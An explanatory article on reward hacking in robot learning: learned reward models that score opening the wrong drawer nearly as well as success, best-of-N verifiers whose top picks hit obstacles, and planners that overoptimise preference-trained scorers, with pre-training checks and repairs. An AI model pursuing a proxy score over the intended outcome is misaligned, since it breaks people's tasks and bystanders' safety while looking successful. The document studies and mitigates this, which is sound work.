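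Two recent models have worked well as training rewards. RoboReward scores a whole attempt from 1, for no success, to 5, for meeting every requirement. *RoboReward* reports that training on these scores raised a robot arm's success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person supplied the rewards. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% for human rewards. Robometer estimates the robot's progress at each frame and the probability that it has finished. In *Robometer*, training on these estimates raised the success of the VLA π0 on one task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, while training on RoboReward's scores reached 55%. Each of these figures comes from 20 trials. RoboReward did worse partly because it often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

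### The reward rises and the task stays undone

A robot that never does the task is the easiest failure to notice. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. After every step, they asked a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, whether the robot had finished, and rewarded the policy whenever the answer was yes. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task in any of five runs.

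The model often output "yes" while the arm was still picking up the nut. On clips cut from expert demonstrations, it output "yes" for 5.3% of those showing an unfinished task but only 0.6% of those with the nut in place. A policy could therefore get more reward by staying in certain unfinished positions than by finishing the task.

Gumbsch and colleagues fix this by rewording the question. A second vision-language model looks at a few labelled demonstrations and the first model's errors, then proposes a new instruction. After 100 rounds, the researchers keep the wording with the best score. The score gives rejecting unfinished clips 100 times as much weight as accepting finished ones. With the new wording for the nut task, the model checks whether the nut is fully seated on the peg with no visible gap. False positives on the demonstration clips fell to zero, and the model now accepted 14.9%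 of the finished ones. When the task was to move a can, false positives fell from 26.1% to zero, but the model also began to reject 31.2% of the finished clips. This is usually a good trade, because missed successes slow learning, while false positives reinforce the wrong behaviour.

On a real arm putting a lid on a pot, the new wording gave a success rate about 20 percentage points higher than the original wording after roughly 100 attempts, and did about as well as a hand-written success test. But every unfinished clip came from an expert attempt that later succeeded. None showed a robot putting the lid on the wrong pot, so a perfect record on these clips doesn't show that the model would reject that mistake.

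### Success and the wrong drawer rise together

Counting how often the nut reaches the peg reveals the first kind of failure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found one that this check misses. Their simulated robot faces a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open and is told to "open the middle drawer". An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It is a wrong-object failure if the robot does not succeed and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open.

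The starting policy was a diffusion policy trained only on demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The remaining 68.7% of attempts failed in other ways, and most of them made little progress.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned this policy with reinforcement learning, using 5,040 attempts per training run. The reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last of eight camera frames. In control runs, the reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions and counted outcomes from the drawers' positions, which are not given to the reward models. The table gives changes in percentage points.

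| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer pulled open, whatever the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The small rise in wrong-object failures under true completion could easily be chance, but the rise under Robometer appeared in all five training runs and in three more on a second machine. Both groups of policies ended about equally far from the starting policy, so heavier training doesn't explain the difference.

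The published recipe penalizes the policy for every step, rewards it for estimated progress and ends the attempt when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, this cut-off ended 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also ended those failures earlier on average, at step 236 of 300 instead of step 295, so the policy received fewer step penalties for opening the wrong drawer.

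Success rose by 10.0 points across all eight Robometer runs, but in about half of the additional successes the robot also pulled the upper drawer open. When the reward was true completion, the robot left the upper drawer alone in about three quarters of the additional successes.

The effect carried over to a real robot arm and cabinet. Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials each with the starting policy, the Robometer policies and the completion policies, without further training. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after Robometer training, compared with 10.0% after completion training. The 95% interval for the difference between the two rewards is about 4 to 25 points, so the direction is much better established than the size. The starting policy succeeded in 10.8% of its trials, the Robometer policies in 17.5% and the completion policies in 20.0%, but 120 trials per group are too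 few to establish either increase.

### Why both outcomes grow

As in the example of the mug behind the toaster, KL-regularised fine-tuning multiplies each outcome's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. This example uses the real starting shares but invented reward scores of 0.6 for a success, 0.55 for the wrong drawer and 0.2 for any other failure. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multipliers are about 3.32, 3.00 and 1.49. Multiplying the starting shares by these gives 0.571, 0.424 and 1.025, and dividing each by their total of 2.02 gives the shares in the fourth column.

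| Outcome | Starting share | Invented score | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.6 | 28.3% | 63.7% | 93.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.55 | 21.0% | 31.7% | 6.3% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.2 | 50.7% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The wrong drawer gains even though it scores below success, because both outscore the common failure and take probability from it. More generally, when optimisation is weak, the growth of an outcome $c$'s share, $p_\beta(c)$, depends on how its average score compares with the average over all attempts:

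$$\left.\frac{d \log p_\beta(c)}{d(1/\beta)}\right|_{1/\beta = 0} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r].$$

The overall average here is about 0.32, so outcomes scoring 0.6 and 0.55 both become more common. These invented scores are close to the real ones. Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 across all attempts.

Optimising so hard that only the best outcome survives, as in the last column, works only if the highest scores belong to successes, but real scores vary within each outcome. Luo and colleagues also studied a second starting policy, which had already had some training on learned rewards. Of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest from this policy and its fine-tuned versions, 13 were wrong-object failures. In another experiment, they froze a policy and trained only the choice of which of 24 fixed noise inputs to give it. Training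 concentrated on the highest-scoring inputs, and in one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4. Optimising more gently doesn't solve the problem either, because wrong-object failures were already rising at the earliest checkpoint.

The formula is only approximate for the main experiments, which limited the size of each update instead of penalising distance from the starting policy. Luo and colleagues tested it by reweighting the starting policy's 512 attempts until their average score had risen as much as it did in training. This gave increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, compared with measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 over eight runs. Reweighting only changes how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, while training can also create new ways of reaching the upper drawer.

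### What the accuracy score hides

Engineers often judge a reward model by how well it separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good. For successes against wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.539, hardly better than guessing. As Luo and colleagues show, the overall figure is a weighted average of the AUROC against wrong-object failures and the AUROC against other failures. If wrong-object failures make up a fraction $q$ of all failures, then

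$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = q \times \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{wrong object}} + (1-q) \times \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{other}}.$$

The equation holds because AUROC is an average over pairs of one success and one failure, and each pair contains either a wrong-object failure or another failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures, so $q$ is 0.17. The AUROC against the other failures was 0.914, which gives

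$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76.

Reporting the two parts of the AUROC separately would reveal the poor ranking, but a good ranking wouldn't guarantee safe training. In the invented example, every success outscores every failure, so both parts equal 1, yet training at $\beta = 0.5$ still makes the wrong drawer more likely. The risk depends on how far wrong-object failures score above the attempts they can replace.

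This also limits the earlier evidence for accurate reward models. In simulation, *RoboReward* found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success rate of a policy trained on it, and concluded that offline accuracy is a useful guide to performance in training. That may be true for success rates, but they also rose in the drawer experiments, and a success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that fails by standing still from one that fails by opening another drawer.

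Luo and colleagues rescored recorded attempts under different instructions to find out what Robometer was responding to. With "pick up the cup", scores fell to almost zero for every outcome. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while the wrong-object failures averaged 0.60, even though they had opened the top drawer. Robometer had evidently learned to recognise drawer opening without learning which drawer the words referred to. RoboReward also scored the middle-drawer attempts higher, but by a smaller margin.

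Robometer's training data may be part of the reason. Like ReWiND, it learned to use the instruction partly from videos that were paired with instructions for other tasks and labelled as zero progress. Two tasks drawn from a million recordings usually differ in much more than which of two neighbouring drawers moves. *Robometer* reports that training on its scores taught π0 to avoid moving the wrong object, so the reward model can sometimes tell objects apart, perhaps more easily when they look different.

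Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on examples of the same action applied to another object in the scene. RoboReward's training data already include similar examples, which pair existing videos with new instructions that the robot fails to carry out or only partly carries out. Language models wrote these instructions. Since RoboReward still gave nearly full marks for opening the wrong drawer, the new examples would probably have to target neighbouring objects much more directly.

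### Predicting the outcome before training

An explanation fitted only to the drawer results would be less convincing, so Luo and colleagues also used it to make predictions for a second task. In this task, a robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or almost the same red, lies nearby.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, regardless of colour. When it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target, so we need to compare the scores for those two outcomes. With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the robot had used. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase decoy stacks only when the near-red decoy was always in that position.

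| Placement | Average score, decoy stacked | Average score, target stacked | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

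All three predictions held. The first two placements used the same cubes, reward model and starting policy, but swapping the cubes' positions changed the result from mostly decoy stacks to no decoy stacks. In the third placement, Robometer scored blue decoys so low that training moved the policy to the first position, which also removed the near-red stacks. When Luo and colleagues rewarded true success in the first placement, the decoy stacks disappeared there too.

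They turn the rule into a check that engineers can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

This took 120 to 512 attempts in their experiments, few enough for a person to label from video if no simulator is available. On videos of the starting policy on the real robot, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have flagged the reward there too.

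Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the whole action-generating network in nine studies, and the check's prediction was correct in all nine. They made seven of those predictions before training. But these studies cover only two tasks and three starting policies.

The fourth step also requires judgement. For the drawer, Luo and colleagues compared wrong-object failures with all attempts. The same comparison would have flagged all three placements of the cubes, because the average over all attempts was only 0.30 to 0.34. They avoided two false alarms because they knew the policy chose by position. An engineer with a large VLA may not know what a given failure would replace.

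Someone also has to think of the failure in advance. If nobody had separated the attempts that pulled the upper drawer from the other failures, the check would have had nothing to compare.

### Putting the other drawer back

Once the check has flagged a reward, engineers have to change it. A small classifier trained on simulator labels worked well as a replacement. When training began from the second starting policy, it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score brought no further benefit. However, the classifier needs the kind of labels that a learned reward is supposed to make unnecessary.

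Luo and colleagues' other repair needs no labels and leaves Robometer unchanged. After an attempt where the robot pulled out the upper drawer, the simulator returns that drawer to its starting position and leaves the arm and the middle drawer where they were. It then renders the eight frames again, and Robometer scores them. The policy no longer gains anything by moving an object the instruction did not name.

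This lowered the average score of the starting policy's wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. Training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as training on true completion. In the cube placement where training on Robometer had produced decoy stacks 69% of the time, there were now none, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, policies trained on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies. Both sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

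Redrawing the frames without moving the objects back did not help, so the benefit comes from moving the objects back. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. It cut successes from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts, because nearly all of the starting policy's successful attempts had nudged another drawer slightly and so lost their reward too.

The repair requires a simulator that can restore each moment of an attempt, and software that can identify the objects named in the instruction. The policies in the hardware test had learned entirely in simulation, and a robot practising in a real kitchen could not re-render its camera images this way. The repair also suits "open the middle drawer" better than "clear the table", which names none of the objects that have to move.

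The reset can also hide damage. If the arm opens the middle drawer and knocks over a glass on the way, the simulator stands the glass up again before Robometer scores the frames. The attempt can then receive as high a reward as one that left the glass alone, so engineers would have to add a separate penalty or limit to protect the glass.

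## Searching for the highest-scoring action at run time

A robot can also drift further from human preferences without any change to its policy if it uses best-of-N, which samples N actions and picks the one a verifier scores highest. As N grows, the choice depends less on which actions are likely under the policy and more on the verifier's scores, including its mistakes. The robot repeats this selection every time it needs a new action.

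Developers use best-of-N because a policy's samples often include a better action than its usual choice. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia et al., 2025) compared sampled actions with those in recorded demonstrations. Picking the closest of 10,000 samples lowered OpenVLA's error by 59.3%. That figure assumes an oracle that always identifies the closest sample, but a robot at work has no recording to compare with. *RoboMonkey* therefore trained a vision-language model to judge which of two actions is closer to what a demonstrator would do. On a real arm with unfamiliar objects and instructions, selecting actions with this verifier raised success from 14 to 24 of 40 trials (35% to 60%). An earlier verifier, V-GPS, achieved 30%, slightly worse than no selection.

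### Why the top score becomes less reliable

Suppose a robot has to put an apple on a plate beside a wine glass. The verifier mispredicts where the glass will be, so it gives its highest score to the rare movement that hits the glass.

| Movement | Share of samples | Verifier's score | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes round the glass to the plate | 20% | 0.8 | 1 |
| Makes slow, harmless progress | 79% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
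| Hits the glass | 1% | 1 | 0 |

The robot hits the glass if at least one of the N sampled actions hits it, which has probability $1 - 0.99^N$. It makes slow progress only if all N make slow progress, which has probability $0.79^N$.

| N | Goes round | Slow progress | Hits the glass | Average score | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 79.0% | 1.0% | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 81.0% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 0.79 | 0.86 |
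| 75 | 47.1% | 0.0% | 52.9% | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.99 | 0.05 |

Sampling ten actions helps a great deal, because the verifier is right about common movements. With 75 samples, the robot does worse than it would with no verifier, even though the average score is higher than with fewer samples. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most.

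Ordinary random error also inflates the top score, but it doesn't make the robot worse. If true value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 10 scores is on average 2.18 above the mean, and that candidate's true value is 1.09 above it. For the best of 100, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77. Half of the apparent gain is error in both cases, but the true value still rises. For it to fall, the errors have to be concentrated among the highest scores, as in the misplaced glass example.

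Researchers first measured the rise and fall in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. They then selected responses with the small models and scored the winners with the large one. For best-of-N, the true score $R$ followed

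$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}},$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls afterwards. The distance $d$ is about 1.2 at N = 10, 1.8 at N = 75 and 3.2 at N = 60,000. A curve that they had chosen using values of N up to 1,000 also held up at 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the similar curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

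Khalaf and colleagues proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that the true value changes direction at most once as N grows, so it may rise or fall throughout instead of peaking. If there is a peak, their HedgeTune algorithm finds the N where it occurs, but the algorithm needs some outputs whose true value is already known.

### Faulty verifiers on 60 robot tasks

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 robot verifiers and calls the question of how far a policy can be optimised against a verifier "largely undeveloped". Two studies from November 2026 begin to answer this question.

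In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 on 60 cases from LIBERO-Safety, whose tasks forbid certain contacts. They ran each case ten times at each of six values of N, from 1 to 75. The verifier was a physics simulator that predicted the next five control steps. It gave equal weight to a safety score, which falls with each predicted violation, and a task score, which rises as the arm approaches, grasps and moves the right object.

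The researchers then put one of three errors into the verifier but did not change the simulated world in which the robot acted. The first error added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. The second made the predicted arm respond too weakly to commands, and the third made it respond too strongly. The table gives results for all 60 cases, and those for the faulty verifier are averaged over the three errors. Safe completion means the robot reached the goal without breaking any constraint.

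| Selection | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, faulty verifier | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, searching with a faulty verifier was no worse than not searching. It improved safe completion by 3.2 points, about half as much as searching with a perfect verifier, but a gain of that size could be due to chance with this number of episodes. It reduced violations only about a fifth as much as the perfect verifier did, and this shortfall is too large to be due to chance.

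The "perfect" verifier is perfect only at predicting the next five steps, and it uses the same hand-written score. Its safe completion rate was already about 50% with five candidates and stayed there with more candidates. The remaining failures must come from the policy's candidates, the short horizon or the score.

Khattar and colleagues also present cases where more search made things worse. They selected these cases after seeing the results, so the next table gives examples of what can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

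| Selected setting | Verifier error | N | Safe completion | Violations | Episodes per figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with a person, hardest level | Arm responds too strongly | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% | 50 |
| Avoiding obstacles, easiest level | Arm responds too strongly | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% | 50 |
| Handing over a soda can | Position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 10 |
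| Placing a banana | Arm responds too weakly | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% | 10 |
| Placing a frying pan | Position noise | 5 → 75 | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 10 |

The robot placed the banana every time, so a completion score would have missed that reversal. But with so many combinations of task and error, a few large swings over ten episodes are to be expected. The first row is better supported, because safe completion still fell from 77% to 64% with 18 runs of each task. The second row's pattern weakened with more runs. In both rows, the verifier's average score for the chosen actions also fell, so neither fits the usual pattern of a rising score and a worsening result.

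Obstacle avoidance with position noise fits it better. When N increased from 30 to 75, the average predicted reward rose from 0.182 to 0.202. When the researchers scored the same actions with the accurate simulator, the average fell slightly, from 0.0229 to 0.0217. The number of episodes completed safely dropped from 16 to 10 out of 50.

### Unsafe actions that look safe

Khattar and colleagues separate two reasons why the robot executes an unsafe action. One is the accepted unsafe choice, in which the verifier predicts the violation but the action's task score outweighs it. Under the published formula, one violation in one of the five steps lowers the safety score by 0.2, while a new grasp raises the task score by 0.4. A robot can therefore touch something forbidden to grasp an object sooner, even with a perfect verifier. Weighted sums in general have this weakness. Discarding every candidate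 with a predicted violation and then picking the best of the rest fixes it.

A missed unsafe choice is one where the verifier predicts no violation but the robot commits one. The strict rule keeps these candidates because they look as safe as the ones that are safe. It can even favour them. For example, if the direct path to the plate runs through the glass and the verifier misses this, the path looks both safe and quick.

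To count missed choices, the researchers took saved decisions from 40 of the cases with position noise and applied the strict rule to the first 5 candidates, then the first 10, and so on up to 75. The number of decisions with a missed unsafe choice rose from 95 to 161. Some of that rise may come from 268 decisions that were left out of the count at 5 candidates because the rule rejected all of them. With 75 candidates, the rule always found one to execute, so those decisions were included, and they could well be the most dangerous ones. Under the other two errors, where the robot used the ordinary weighted score, missed choices also rose with N, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

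A filter cannot remove these actions if its only information is that the verifier predicts no violation. A wider safety margin, such as counting any predicted pass within 20 cm of the glass as a collision, would catch some of them but also reject many harmless movements. Otherwise, the robot needs information the verifier lacks, for example from a second camera or a force sensor.

### The drawer that stayed shut

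Khattar and colleagues built their verifier's errors by hand, whereas *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied the errors of reward models trained on preferences. At each step, the planner takes a behaviour-cloned policy's plan for the next 20 steps, makes 256 noisy copies, scores them, and executes the first action of their weighted average. The weights are almost equal at a high temperature setting, and lowering the temperature shifts nearly all the weight to the top-scored plan, as in best-of-N. The planner predicted movements with the true simulator, so the losses came from scoring and searching rather than from inaccurate physics.

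Two of the tasks used simulated walkers, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper, and crowd workers supplied 2,000 comparisons for each. In the other tasks, a simulated arm opened a drawer, slid a plate or opened a window. A program supplied noisy comparisons for these arm tasks, and the two researchers also judged pairs of clips for the drawer and the plate without knowing which clip was better. The table gives average true return, which is the total reward under the task's real objective.

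| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With the human labels, hard search reduced the cloned policy's return by 76%. The drawer opened in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 10 of 10 for the cloned policy. The arm typically pulled at the air about 10 cm in front of the handle. Hard search also hurt the hopper with the true reward, so the learned scorer doesn't cause every loss. On the window task, search helped with every number of labels tested.

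The scorers' accuracy on held-out comparisons ranged from 0.75 to 0.97, and search never opened the drawer when it used the most accurate one. The person who labeled that scorer's 300 pairs agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they decided, but marked 55 as too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs by true return instead, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did so again in 6 of 10 runs after they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they kept only the pairs that the person had decided, and ranked those correctly, it never opened the drawer. The planner chooses among noisy copies of one plan, so it depends on the close comparisons that people skip.

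A simpler best-of-N test gave similar results. With a verifier trained on 500 synthetic pairs, choosing among 16 noisy actions instead of executing a single one lowered the return from 755 to 530 on the drawer task and from 878 to 375 on the plate task. With 2,000 pairs, selection helped at every N.

### How much gain a planner can count on

Bakshi and Bose derive a limit on the damage from the scorer's errors. Let plan $i$ have true return $J_i$ and predicted return $\hat J_i$, so that the scorer's error is $e_i = \hat J_i - J_i$. Without search, each of the $N$ plans has weight $1/N$. Search changes this to $w_i/N$, where the $w_i$ average 1. The true gain $\Delta$ and the predicted gain $\hat\Delta$ are then

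$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i-1)\,J_i, \qquad \hat\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i-1)\,\hat J_i.$$

Subtract one from the other, and only the errors remain. Because the terms $w_i - 1$ add up to zero, the average error $\bar e$ can be taken out without changing the result:

$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i-1)(e_i-\bar e).$$

An error that affects every plan equally therefore does no harm. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the average product of two lists of numbers is at most the product of their root-mean-square sizes, so

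$$\hat\Delta - \Delta \le \sigma_e\, s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i-1)^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors across the plans, and $s$ measures how far search has moved from weighting the plans equally. The true gain is at least the predicted gain minus $\sigma_e s$.

Best-of-N puts all the weight on one plan, so $s = \sqrt{N-1}$. If the scores are normally distributed with a spread of 1, the best of 10 plans scores on average 1.54 above the mean and $s$ is 3, so a gain is guaranteed only if the error spread $\sigma_e$ is below about 0.51. The best of 100 scores on average 2.51 above the mean, but $s$ is 9.95, so $\sigma_e$ must be below about 0.25. The more plans the robot samples, the more accurate the scorer must be to guarantee a gain.

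Sometimes no amount of search is guaranteed to help. By the same inequality, the predicted gain can't exceed $\hat\sigma s$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the spread of the scores, so the guaranteed gain is at most $(\hat\sigma - \sigma_e)s$. If the errors vary at least as much as the scores, this bound is zero or less, and the safest choice is to weight all plans equally. With returns put on the scorer's scale, a guarantee is possible only if scores and true returns are positively correlated across the planner's own proposals. The drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its correlation on the proposals was only 0.07, which makes the error spread 99.8% of the score spread.

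When the errors vary less than the scores, the best worst-case guarantee comes from weights of the form

$$w_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat J_i - c}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $c$ is a cut-off that makes the weights average 1 and $\lambda$ is the temperature. Plans below the cut-off get no weight. As $\lambda$ falls, the search becomes harder and the product $\lambda s$ falls from the score spread towards zero. The rule is to stop when $\lambda s = \sigma_e$. Tested with the true error spread at 2,042 states, it never lost. Ordinary hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations of plan return.

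The guarantee covers one decision and the next 20 steps. It also compares search with the average noisy plan, which is worse than the policy's own plan. On the drawer task, averaging the noisy plans scores 852 and running the policy directly scores 898, so a planner can meet the guarantee and still do worse than the policy alone.

### What the repairs fix

The mildest fix is to stop always choosing the highest-scoring candidate. Soft best-of-N instead draws a candidate at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{score})$. In the apple example, setting $\beta$ to 5 with 75 candidates would reduce hits on the glass from 53% to about 6% and raise the average value from 0.47 to about 0.7. Taking the highest-scoring of only ten candidates would raise the average value further, to 0.86. But choosing a good $\beta$ or number of candidates requires knowing where the verifier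 makes errors.

Khattar and colleagues tried four values of $\beta$ at N = 75. For the arm that responded too weakly, the best value raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. For the arm that responded too strongly, safe completion rose from 47.8% to 52.2%. With position noise, it rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. The best value differed for each error, and the researchers compared the values on the same cases that they report, which biases the best results upward. The first two safe completion rates are also higher than the 49.8% achieved by taking a perfect verifier's top choice, so part of the benefit may come from following a five-step score less strictly, whether or not its predictions are correct.

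Recalibration changes how much safety and task progress count in the score. Khattar and colleagues fitted one pair of weights for each error, to maximise the accurate simulator's score. At N = 75, when the predicted arm responded too strongly, 43 of 50 episodes of the hardest tasks with a person finished safely, compared with 34 for soft selection with the original weights. Across all 57 cases outside the fitting set, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. When the predicted arm responded too weakly, recalibration reduced safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. For position noise, the fitted weight on safety was zero, which removed the only part of the score that protected bystanders. The verifier's warnings were apparently so unreliable that ignoring them gave the best average score, but violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

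Bakshi and Bose's stopping rule needs an estimate of the error spread. Disagreement among several scorers underestimates this spread by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels make the same mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead rank 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and count how often the scorer agrees. Under a normal model, agreement on two thirds of the pairs implies a correlation of 0.5, which puts the error spread at 87% of the score spread.

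When pairs were ranked by true return, this rule was the safest repair tested. The robot succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks, and with the human-labelled scorer the rule prevented any search. But the robot earned only 94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer task and 86% on the plate task, so switching the planner off would have been better. The rule beat the cloned policy on the hopper, 539 to 502, but fell short on the cheetah, 357 to 412. On the window task, the rule was conservative and lost some of the benefit of searching.

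A deployed robot needs a person to rank the 100 pairs. When the author whose labels had trained the scorer ranked them, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it opened in all 10. Correcting for the pairs that the first author had called ties also raised the result to 10 of 10. Wan and colleagues propose a related check for trained policies, in which a panel of verifiers not used in training then scores the rollouts that the training verifier passed. This check, too, depends on the panel not missing the same failures as the training verifier.

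More labels of the same kind improve results only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the gain from optimising against a learned reward has an upper limit that grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, regardless of how much searching is done. Ignoring constants, doubling the limit would require increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 100 million. The paper's experiments used language models, and its theorem assumes that people choose the comparisons before anyone knows which candidates will matter.

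Another repair is to label the planner's own choices. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 ordinary drawer comparisons, let the planner search against it, and collected 250 more comparisons from the resulting episodes. Hard search with the new scorer achieved a return of 834 and opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, compared with a return of 504 and 11 of 20 runs for a scorer trained on 500 ordinary comparisons. When they also lowered the scores of plans on which five such scorers disagreed, the return rose to 975, above the cloned policy's 898, and all 10 runs succeeded. This helped more than any other repair, but they tested it only on the drawer, with synthetic labels and one round of relabelling. Collecting these comparisons on a real robot would mean letting the arm act on a scorer known to be faulty.

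## Cars on public roads: rolling stops, speed settings and school buses

In October 2020, Tesla released a feature called "rolling stop", which let some of its cars pass stop signs without stopping. The feature was part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises. Outsiders rarely learn why a deployed car broke a traffic rule, but here Tesla had to explain the cause to the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

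According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car rolled through a stop sign only if seven conditions held. The driver had to enable the feature in the settings. The intersection had to be an all-way stop, and every road entering it had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car had to be moving at less than 5.6 mph, have a sufficient view, and detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

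Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles to switch off their "rolling stop" feature with a software update. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* calls the recall proactive, though it followed two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries.

The feature saved the driver a few seconds at each stop sign, but a pedestrian had to rely on the car having detected her. A car moving at 5.6 mph covers 2.5 metres every second, whereas a full stop gives the driver and the pedestrian time to look again.

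Engineers had deliberately programmed the rolling stops, so neither clumsiness nor imitation explains them, and the repair was easy. A year later, Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 vehicles with FSD, and NHTSA's examples again included incomplete stops, along with speeding. Tesla had promised to keep the rolling-stop feature disabled in later software. If it kept that promise, something else caused the new incomplete stops.

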